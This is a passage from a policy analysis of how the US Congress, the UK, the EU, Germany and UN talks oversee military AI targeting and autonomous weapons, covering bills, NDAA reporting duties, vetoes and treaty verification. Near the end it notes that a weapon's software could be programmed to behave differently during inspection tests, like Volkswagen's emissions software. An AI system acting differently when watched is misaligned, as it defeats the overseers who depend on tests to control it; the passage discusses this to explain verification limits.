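Gillibrand's list is the most usable, because an inspector can check whether a system assigns risk scores without first settling a constitutional argument. Arms Control Today describes the committee's protections as less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. But Gillibrand's list protects only "United States persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student at a protest would have less protection than under Coons-Reed.

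Her exceptions also contain a loophole. The Pentagon could still use AI to "identify, assess, or warn of" a specific and credible threat to its people or bases. If the protest took place outside a base, an analyst could argue that finding a specific threat required looking at everyone there first. Requiring the Pentagon to have evidence of the threat before searching would close most of that loophole.

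The Coons-Reed exception needs a similarly small fix. Congress could replace "applicable provisions of law" with a list of the surveillance statutes it means, and state that buying data doesn't avoid the need for a warrant. The Pentagon could then still translate a suspected spy's calls under a court order, but it couldn't run the protest search.

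## How the US Congress can set and enforce limits

Tightening a loosely worded clause is much easier than getting Congress to pass the change and then finding out whether the Pentagon obeys it. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) gives members a chance each year to pass such changes and check compliance. Because they treat it as a bill that has to pass, they also attach other policies to it. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the 2019 act effectively stopped the government from using companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

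### Statutes and money

A statute binds later presidents, unlike the 2022 policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The 2026 act's ban on certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a simple example. An official who wants to use a banned product must either ask Congress to change the law or break it, and an inspector can detect a violation by checking which software is on a computer.

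The executive can weaken a vague law, such as one requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", by interpreting it narrowly, and Pentagon lawyers might never publish the interpretation. Courts seldom correct such readings. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over two Yemeni men killed by an American drone because it considered the strike a political question. Congress therefore usually has to enforce its own rules on weapons.

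Control of spending is Congress's strongest means of setting and enforcing limits. Officials can't lawfully spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and doing so knowingly is a crime. The 2023 bill on nuclear launch would have denied federal money for the uses it prohibited. Congress can also attach conditions. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the 2027 draft would bar reducing American forces in Korea until the defence secretary certifies that the reduction is in the national interest. Senior commanders would also have to assess the risk independently.

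The same approach would work for the drone that attacks rocket trucks by itself when its link is jammed. Congress could withhold money for fielding it until the secretary certified that it had passed realistic tests, and require the Pentagon's test director to send a separate assessment. Congress would then learn of any disagreement between the two before the drone was used in war. But a certification can be one sentence long, and officials might avoid the requirement by describing the drone as semi-autonomous or paying for it from another account.

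Congress sometimes withholds unrelated funding until it receives information. The 2026 act held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon provided unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could use a similar clause to demand the findings on the Minab school. This method works better for obtaining a single document than for continuing supervision, because the pressure ends when the document arrives.

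### Reports and advance notice

A reporting duty makes officials collect information they might prefer not to have. Under the 2025 act, the Pentagon must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so the committees should at least learn which weapons passed the senior review. But the Pentagon can submit a late or uninformative report, or classify most of it.

Congress can make a reporting requirement harder to evade by specifying what the report must contain. The U.S. Senate text of the Coons-Reed bill requires an annual report until 2037 "on the administration of this section" but doesn't specify its contents, so a two-page letter would probably comply. Congress could instead require the report to state how many weapons the reviewers approved, refused and exempted, and how many weapons attacked something they shouldn't have.

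Reports usually arrive after an action, so Congress sometimes requires notice beforehand. The Senate committee's draft would require an assessment at least 120 days before the Pentagon reduces its troops in a NATO country. Gillibrand's 15-day notice for high-consequence uses of AI is similar. Notice gives members time to ask questions, hold a hearing or pass a law. The executive can avoid giving notice by declaring an emergency or deciding that the action isn't covered.

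The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days after granting it, which is a long time in a fast war. If the Pentagon had waived the review of a weapon on 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, the notice could lawfully have arrived as late as 30 March. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the war's first month.

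### Hearings and audits

At a hearing, members of Congress can ask questions that a written report leaves unanswered. They could usefully ask Central Command how many of Maven's proposals its staff rejected on the first day in Iran. The witness would have to give a number, admit that nobody had counted, or refuse to answer in front of the committee.

Witnesses at hearings can ask to answer in a closed session, promise to reply later or point to an unfinished investigation, as the Pentagon could when asked about Minab. The majority party controls the agenda and usually the power to subpoena, so hearings are weakest when the president's party runs the committee and doesn't want to embarrass him.

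Individual members can send letters, though Gallego's questions about the directive were still unanswered a week later. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on a new Pentagon committee on advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members can keep a project from losing priority at the Pentagon. A letter from the majority party probably has a better chance of getting a response, because its members can more easily follow up with a hearing.

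Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine files and interview staff, so they don't depend on what witnesses choose to tell them. Congress learned through such an audit that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts. The GAO could also audit targeting. Its auditors could use a random sample of 400 strike records to estimate the share of approvals that took under 30 seconds, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, even if there were many thousands of strikes.

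That audit would depend on the Pentagon keeping the records and handing them over. The GAO can sue for access, but in 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO didn't appeal. It also can't make an agency follow its recommendations. Audits therefore work best when a committee makes next year's funding conditional on the agency acting on the findings.

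### Duties already in law

Congress has used reporting duties far more than prohibitions to supervise autonomous weapons. The main duties in the last three acts are these:

| Act | Section | What the Pentagon must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 251 | Brief the defence committees on changes to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for them | Within 30 days of a change |
| 2025 | 1066 | Report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
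| 2026 | 1061 | Notify the committees of waivers of the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of a waiver |
| 2026 | 1513 | Develop a security framework for AI systems and apply it to contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 2026 | 1533 | Develop a standard way to assess AI models, then assess the major systems in use | June 2027 and January 2028 |
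| 2026 | 1534 | Set up a task force on isolated environments where staff can try out AI | Briefing by 1 August 2026 |
| 2026 | 1535 | Form a committee to write policy on advanced AI, including limits that preserve human decision-making | Report by 31 January 2027 |

Section 251 applies to the update that President Trump ordered in June. If the Pentagon has changed the directive without publishing the change, it must still brief the committees. But section 251 covers only that directive, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress about the targeting doctrine approved in April, which may matter more to the people who supervise strikes. Congress could close this gap by requiring a briefing on any policy change that reduces the human role in the use of force, whichever document contains it.

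The duty to report waivers also has a gap. If the Pentagon expects to waive the review of the rocket-truck drone for six months but the waiver lasts two years, Section 1061 requires no second notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring one whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Otherwise, they warn, a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual reports. A drone that the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so this notice requirement would not cover it either.

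Section 1533 covers decision-support systems, so it is potentially the most useful provision for overseeing targeting. But the duty to assess applies only to "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Maven surely qualifies. A specialised model that drafts target lists for one headquarters might not, even if it influences thousands of strikes. The XVIII Airborne Corps did the work of 2,000 people with 20, so the number of users is a poor guide to the harm a system could do. A better test would be whether the system affects decisions to use force.

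The committee on advanced AI has an ambitious task but no staff or budget of its own. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and they found no public sign by the end of June that it existed, although the deadline for setting it up was 1 April. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation, and without an early reporting date Congress can learn little about whether the Pentagon has complied.

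Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks. A month after Congress passed it, Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy memo that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Officials could comply with the section by writing an analysis that reaches the conclusion Hegseth has already announced, so Congress would need to see the evidence behind the analysis.

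### The bills of 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of AI prompted much of the year's legislation. Senator Elissa Slotkin responded first, in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide". It presents three prohibitions, which cover nuclear launch, domestic monitoring and autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the defence secretary could waive the prohibition on lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances", provided that the system made no more errors than trained human operators.

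Gillibrand followed on 2 June with a longer set of bans and required reviews. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes her as saying she aimed "not to stifle technological progress" but to set clear rules that keep humans in charge. Kelly's bill, from the same period, focused on designing weapons so that people could understand and stop them.

Coons and Reed introduced their bill on 8 June, two days before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, presents the bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. Arms Control Today reported that the Republican majority nevertheless accepted the text into the committee's draft.

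The bill probably succeeded because Reed and Coons, who wrote it, hold senior positions and because it also promotes military AI. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. The bill makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so Republicans who wanted faster adoption could support it.

The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the AI rules because it covered the whole $1.14 trillion bill. Kelly himself voted no, citing the cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer.

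Parts of the draft go further than its sources. It bans autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement and drops Slotkin's waiver. Just Security considers the ban stronger without the waiver, but this is doubtful because the draft doesn't address the waiver already in Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether that waiver would survive, which one more sentence in the draft could settle. The draft also requires training in how to question and override an AI system. Its assessment of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills resembles a bill by Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton.

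The full Senate then failed to take up the bill. On 14 July a motion to move towards debate got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senators made further motions to take it up later that month. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved.

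The House version has fewer detailed rules but covers more software. Its section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That description fits Maven, which the Senate draft may not cover. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

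The best outcome would combine the House provision's broader scope with the Senate draft's specific duties, so that the rules require records and a real means of intervention for targeting software. The House provision gives the Pentagon a year to write the rules and lets it decide most of their substance. The Senate draft specifies more of the substance but concentrates on weapons.

Both chambers released new versions of the bill on 8 December, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water resources act and a forestry act, so the negotiators had much else to settle. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a pilot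 programme on data security for AI. They have no section on Directive 3000.09 or on human control of weapons, but both chambers had placed those rules in later titles of their summer drafts. It is still unclear which of those rules will become law. Section 1524's wording on software that recommends action is the most important clause to look for in the final act, because so much of the targeting in Iran relied on such software.

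### The 30-day objection

The Coons-Reed bill would let the defence secretary exempt an unmonitored weapon judged safer than supervised ones, unless a defence committee objected within 30 days. This clause would give committees more direct power over weapons than anything Congress has enacted.

The sponsors seem to have expected human supervision of some weapons to end this way. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* quotes their memo as requiring oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". If software keeps improving, more weapons will qualify under the clause each year.

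The Supreme Court almost certainly wouldn't let the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber block exemptions by objecting to them. If any one of these four committees could do so, 14 senators would be enough to stop an exemption, because the Senate Armed Services Committee has 27 members.

The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* limits Congress's power to overturn executive decisions without passing a law. Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel a suspension by its own vote, and the House did so in 1975. The Court ruled seven to two that the House had no such power. It reasoned that Congress is making law when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, so both chambers must pass the measure, and the president must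 sign it or Congress must override a veto.

A committee's objection under the Coons-Reed bill would have the same defect as the veto in *Chadha*. It would bar the secretary from exempting a weapon that the secretary could otherwise exempt. The committee would thus change the secretary's legal powers without any role for the president or a vote of either chamber, whereas a full chamber had at least approved the veto in *Chadha*.

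Defenders of the clause could reply that both chambers and the president, by enacting the bill, would have agreed that the exemption takes effect only if the committees stay silent. Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his dissent, but the majority rejected it. He also pointed out that nearly 200 laws contained such vetoes, which Congress had come to rely on when it delegated power. That practical point is a good one, but it would be reckless to base a safeguard for weapons on a dissent.

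A ruling against the clause might leave Congress worse off than if it had never written it. In *Chadha* the Court removed only the veto, so immigration officials kept the power to suspend deportations without the check that Congress had attached. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Court explained that the rest of a law survives unless Congress wouldn't have passed it without the veto. Under that test, the secretary might be able to exempt unmonitored weapons simply by sending a notice, or the whole exemption might fall. The bill doesn't specify which, but one added sentence could make the exemption valid only if the objection power is.

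The dispute might never reach a court. Presidents since 1983 have often signed bills containing committee vetoes while announcing that they would treat the vetoes as requests for consultation. A president could do the same here, and the secretary could then proceed despite a committee's objection.

Committees still have influence without a legal veto, because they help decide next year's budget. The Pentagon normally asks for their approval before moving large sums between programmes, even though the law doesn't require it. But in March 2019 it moved $1 billion towards barriers on the Mexican border despite an objection from the House Armed Services Committee. An informal veto fails when the president cares enough about the outcome, as a president probably would about a valuable new weapon during a war.

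The clause has practical problems as well. The 30 days are calendar days, so if a notice were sent at the start of the August recess, the period could end before members returned. The notice has to describe the intended use, but not the tests that showed the weapon to be safer. The exemption has no end date. An exempted weapon would also lose the protection of the test director's duties, which apply only to systems covered by the bill's general policy. The bill's prohibition on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply.

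Congress has several lawful alternatives:

| Mechanism | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a waiting period | The exemption takes effect | A new law |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | The exemption takes effect | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| Joint resolution of approval | The exemption never starts | Either chamber declines to pass it |
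| Temporary exemption | The exemption lapses | Either chamber declines to renew it |

A joint resolution is legally equivalent to a bill, so it satisfies *Chadha*. A joint resolution of disapproval is the obvious substitute, but it is weak because the president would normally veto a resolution that blocked his own defence secretary. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, compared with 14 senators under the Coons-Reed clause.

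Arms sales show what usually happens. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the arms export law so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution. It has never blocked a sale that way. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

A joint resolution of approval is the better choice for unmonitored weapons. The Pentagon would have to persuade majorities in both chambers, and a president couldn't use a veto to overturn a refusal. The main danger is that Congress might delay a useful weapon for reasons unrelated to safety, as happened to the whole defence bill in July when 50 votes weren't enough. The law should therefore guarantee a vote within a fixed time and let the Senate approve the weapon by a simple majority. In the meantime, troops could use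 the weapon under supervision. For emergencies, Congress could allow a 90-day exemption that lapses unless both chambers approve a longer one.

### Secrecy and expertise

Each of these tools depends on members understanding what the Pentagon sends them. For the most secret programmes, the law lets the defence secretary limit reporting to eight people, the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defence committees. They can't discuss the programme openly with colleagues or outside experts, and few of their aides have the necessary clearance. If the rocket-truck drone were in such a programme, nearly everyone voting on its budget wouldn't know that it could attack without an operator.

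Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy that learned which vehicles a drone recognises could disguise its launchers. But disclosing how many weapons reviewers refused last year wouldn't help an enemy do that. Section 1061 sensibly requires an unclassified notice of each waiver, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress could apply the same format to the annual report on autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part, which could otherwise sit unread in a committee's files.

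Congress has less technical expertise than it once had. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions for more than two decades. The GAO now has a science and technology team that does some of the same work, but committee staff still draft complex rules in a hurry. The Coons-Reed bill cites subsection (c) for exemptions that are in subsection (d), and Gillibrand's bill contradicts itself on nuclear launch.

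Those slips are easy to correct, but it takes a specialist to notice that a three-year approval makes little sense for software that changes weekly, or to ask whether a test used the same images as the training data. Companies and the Pentagon have such specialists and readily brief congressional staff, but both want their systems approved. A few permanent specialists with clearances, working for the committees or the GAO, would cost very little compared with a $1.14 trillion bill. They could also read the annual reports closely enough to spot omissions.

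### The objection that laws are too slow or rigid

Critics of detailed legislation argue that AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws, and the record from 2026 partly supports them. Slotkin introduced her bill in March, and as of early December none of the main proposals had become law. Senator Mike Rounds estimates that policy on this technology can go out of date within six months. If he is right, some of the proposals would be obsolete before they took effect.

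Coons and Reed (2026) accept in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that the United States has to move quickly, but argue that "speed must be matched with care". In their memo to Axios, the sponsors go further and call human oversight the foundation of "sustainable, confident adoption". That is plausible, since commanders are more likely to use a weapon they trust, but the sponsors present it as an argument, not a finding.

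Delegating the details to the Pentagon isn't necessarily faster. Section 1533 delegates them and gives officials until June 2027, about a year and a half after Congress passed the law, to finish the assessment framework. Officials then have until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A drone with weekly software updates would go through about 75 versions by the first deadline and more than 100 by the second. Congress set those deadlines, and it could have required a simpler interim assessment within months.

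A required test score or a list of approved models may be obsolete within a year, but a duty to record who approved a strike, or to tell Congress when the Pentagon waives a review, would still make sense for the software of 2036. Congress can put these lasting duties in statute and let the Pentagon update the test methods, provided that it has to report and explain each change.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a more detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. An expiry date would suit numerical limits and technical standards, but it would be risky for the basic safeguards, because a deadlocked Congress could let them lapse without voting to remove them. Permanent rules can still be corrected, since the yearly NDAA already gives members a regular chance to amend them.

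## Parliaments elsewhere and international commitments

The British Parliament has no annual defence bill like the NDAA in which to include rules on military AI, so it supervises the technology mostly through inquiries, to which the government responds. The main inquiry was by a House of Lords committee under Lord Lisvane, which spent about a year studying AI in weapon systems. Its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, made 36 conclusions and recommendations. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a commentary by the British campaign group Drone Wars, calls the conclusions "hardly radical", since the committee's members all came from the country's political and security establishment, but it considers several recommendations useful.

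### The Lords report and the government's reply

The UK House of Lords committee wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, especially when forces select and attack targets. It also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, from February 2024, accepted much of the committee's language but rejected several of its specific requests.

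| What the Lords asked for | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| A working definition of autonomous weapons | No |
| Yearly figures for defence spending on AI | Too hard to calculate for now, because AI is a component of larger systems |
| Proof that legal reviews can handle weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | A new review after "material changes", but no thresholds |
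| Training that lets operators override a system | Yes |
| Published minutes from the ministry's AI ethics panel | Yes |
| An international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | A promise of human political control over British nuclear weapons, whatever AI they use |
| Enough time and information for Parliament to scrutinise policy | Yes in principle, with classified matters handled separately |

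The government refused to define autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning them. It also objected that the Lords' definition was based on what a system could do, without regard to the controls around it, so a ban based on it might cover weapons that never act autonomously in practice. This objection is fair for a drone like the Altius, whose crews can choose to require approval. But a definition doesn't have to lead to a ban, and without one, members of Parliament can't usefully ask how many autonomous weapons the forces own. The UN negotiators have since settled on a capability-based understanding.

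The House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, on a motion that the House "takes note" of it, which does not commit the government to any action (Hansard, 2024). The committee has no current inquiries. A later House of Commons report dealt with AI capacity and expertise in defence rather than with who checks the software.

The Ministry of Defence's published *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that officials asked the panel how to put the ministry's forthcoming AI rules into practice, rather than asking for comments on the text.

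### The ministry's own rules

The Ministry of Defence published those rules, JSP 936, in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They cover much more software than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. They apply to tools that recommend courses of action and to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, so a British equivalent of Maven would have to comply. Common office tools are exempt where the risk is low.

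A team developing such a tool has to assess its ethical risks at the outset and again after any material change. If the system has several modes, the team must assess each one. For the drone that picks its own targets when its link is jammed, that would include the jammed mode, even if crews rarely use it. The rating then determines who has to approve the project:

- minor and moderate risks stay with the service or agency concerned;
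- major risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments;
- severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers.

If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This duty to stop is clearer than anything in the American drafts, but it still depends on people noticing the behaviour.

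The weak point is how teams calculate the rating. They use the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended", and for a targeting tool the main control is usually the person who reviews its suggestions. If a team assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of wrong targets but they catch only 20%, eight times as many get through as the team expected. The team could then rate the tool as moderate and never send it to anyone senior. Most of this problem would be fixed if teams needed evidence from trials with real reviewers before counting them as a control.

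Some useful provisions in Britain's JSP 936 are only recommendations. When software advises an operator, the team "should" identify alternative sources of information and their origins. In JSP 936, "should" means good practice and "must" means an obligation, so a British commander has no firm duty to consult a second source like the one the US House bill would require.

JSP 936 is internal policy, which ministers can change without a vote. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. At least just over half of the organisations had introduced training or guidance on AI ethics. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as "at a formative stage".

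Each organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. *Laying the Groundwork* summarises those statements for the public, but it assesses how well organisations are set up, not the wider effects of the AI they use. The ministry could publish the number of systems at each risk level without identifying any of them, which would give members of Parliament something concrete to ask about. They have reason to ask soon, because in 2025 British forces tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia. It was meant to cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

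### What the European Parliament can demand

The European Parliament has less power over armed forces than any national parliament in the EU, because defence remains a national responsibility. It can't order a government to hand over a weapon's legal review or a strike record. Under the EU treaties, the EU's foreign policy chief must consult it on the main choices in common defence policy, and members can ask questions and make recommendations. In 2018 the Parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by a large majority, but the resolution was not binding. Its 2026 workshop on human control could inform members but not bind a defence ministry. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses.

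The European Parliament passes the EU's budget and spending laws jointly with the member governments. One of those laws set up the European Defence Fund, worth nearly €8 billion from 2021 to 2027. The fund can't support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people, so a company has to satisfy officials on this point before it receives a grant.

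The condition is easy to meet because it requires only the "possibility" of human control. A drone with an approval mode offers that possibility even if its crew switches the mode off. The condition also covers only strikes against people, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to a drone that targets trucks, even though a strike could kill the driver. Any government can also build the excluded weapon with its own money. Parliament could tighten the wording when it negotiates the next fund, for example by requiring human control in every mode.

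### The Bundestag and the choice of tools

The German government needs the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court established this requirement in 1994, and an act of 2005 set out the procedure. The government's request has to state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency, the government may deploy forces first and seek approval afterwards. The British government can legally deploy forces without Parliament's approval. It usually consults the House of Commons, which voted against strikes on Syria in 2013, but it struck Syria in 2018 without consulting the Commons first.

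The Bundestag's power to approve military deployments barely covers the choice of AI tools. The "capabilities" listed in a deployment request are usually broad functions such as reconnaissance or command support. Either could include a decision-support system that ranks people for attack, and members voting on the request might never learn of it. If the army replaced that software halfway through the mission, the mandate would stay the same.

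The Bundestag has more direct control over purchases. The defence ministry has long had to submit contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and members used this requirement to delay armed drones for years. The Social Democrats refused to support them in December 2020, and the committee approved missiles for Germany's Heron drones only in April 2022. Targeting software is less conspicuous than a drone and can escape this review, because it may cost less than €25 million, arrive as an update to something the army already owns, or belong to an ally. NATO's military command bought a version of Maven in 2025, and no German contract for it had to go before the committee.

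The Bundestag's best tool for examining a decision after the fact is its defence committee, which can turn itself into a committee of inquiry with the power to summon witnesses. A quarter of the committee's members can force it to do so. In the US Congress, that power usually belongs to the majority.

The committee used this power after September 2009, when a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers. The strike killed around 100 people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. The colonel had relied on aircraft video and a single informant, who said that only insurgents were present. Committee members questioned the colonel and senior ministers. No AI was involved, but a committee holding a similar inquiry into an AI-assisted strike could demand records of what the officer saw on screen and how long he or she took to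 decide, provided the army had kept them.

A simple way to bring AI into the Bundestag's vote on a military deployment would be for the government to list in each request any software that recommends targets, and promise to return to the Bundestag before adding more. Members couldn't judge the software's accuracy from a list, but they could refuse consent until they saw test results.

### Voluntary promises between states

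A parliament can bind only its own government, and governments often argue that restraint is dangerous if their enemies don't share it. The British government made this argument in its reply to the Lords, warning that adversaries will use legal instruments to constrain others while developing unsafe weapons themselves. States have responded with promises to each other, nearly all voluntary.

| Commitment | What it covers | Who agreed | Who resisted or stayed out | Legal force |
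|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Military AI generally | More than 50 states, led by the US | China and Russia | None |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Military AI generally | About 60 states, including the US | China | None |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Military AI generally | 35 of 85 states attending | The US and China | None |
| UN exchanges, Geneva, June 2026 | Military AI generally | An informal discussion | Not applicable | None |
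| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Autonomous weapons | The parties to a UN weapons convention, by consensus | The US and Russia opposed a mandate for a treaty | Undecided |

The political declaration has the most practical content of the voluntary texts. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that training should reduce automation bias, and that forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Coons-Reed bill describes its stop control in almost the same words. The declaration's February 2023 version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

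REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. Support has shrunk as the summits have produced more texts. The United States, which by the end of 2026 had used AI targeting on the largest known scale, endorsed the 2024 blueprint but declined to sign the 2026 declaration.

Human Rights Watch complains that these initiatives use only abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure duties states already have. In its briefing for the June exchanges, it proposed an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and commanders may say they had no time for more. Human Rights Watch makes a good legal argument that a military that chose a faster method of attack shouldn't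 be able to use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. States could accept that principle without agreeing on any definition of AI.

States have made their weakest promises about decision-support systems, the software that militaries already use most. These systems appear only in voluntary texts and discussions, while the talks that might produce binding rules deal with autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that states could add decision-support systems to the existing weapons talks, start a separate process, or take no special approach. They conclude that the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these choices. Adding decision-support systems to the weapons talks would probably be a mistake now, because it would give reluctant states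 another reason to delay. A separate process could start with the human review of recommendations, where these systems differ most from autonomous weapons.

### The November decision in Geneva

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reported a slower plan from the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Both plans would have aimed at a treaty from the start.

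According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the UN conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument" on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block it.

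Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have to produce a text, and a finished text is harder to dismiss than another discussion, but Russia and the United States can still insist in 2028 that it remain voluntary.

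Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had stalled or produced too little. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way would probably be stricter and finished sooner, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to use the weapons. The better course is to use the two years in Geneva and keep the option of negotiating elsewhere as a threat.

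The law of armed conflict still binds every party to a war, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. The November decision adds no obligations for weapons in use today.

### Why outsiders can't see human control

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, a problem that older arms agreements mostly avoided. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but two drones may look identical even if only one waits for a person's approval. A technician can also remove that requirement overnight with a software update.

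Inspecting the software would help only briefly, because the owner could change it after the inspectors left. The software could also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran, and a weapon could similarly be programmed to hold its fire during a test. Human control also depends on things outside the weapon, such as training and the number of targets each officer has to review. JSP 936 similarly explains that the ministry can't publish a list of acceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is.

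Some arms rules have worked without inspections. States have largely kept to a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which is part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held. But such lasers offered little military advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also has no inspection system, and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Autonomous weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their communications offer a large advantage, so the temptation to cheat would be closer to that with biological weapons.

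### Proposals for checking compliance

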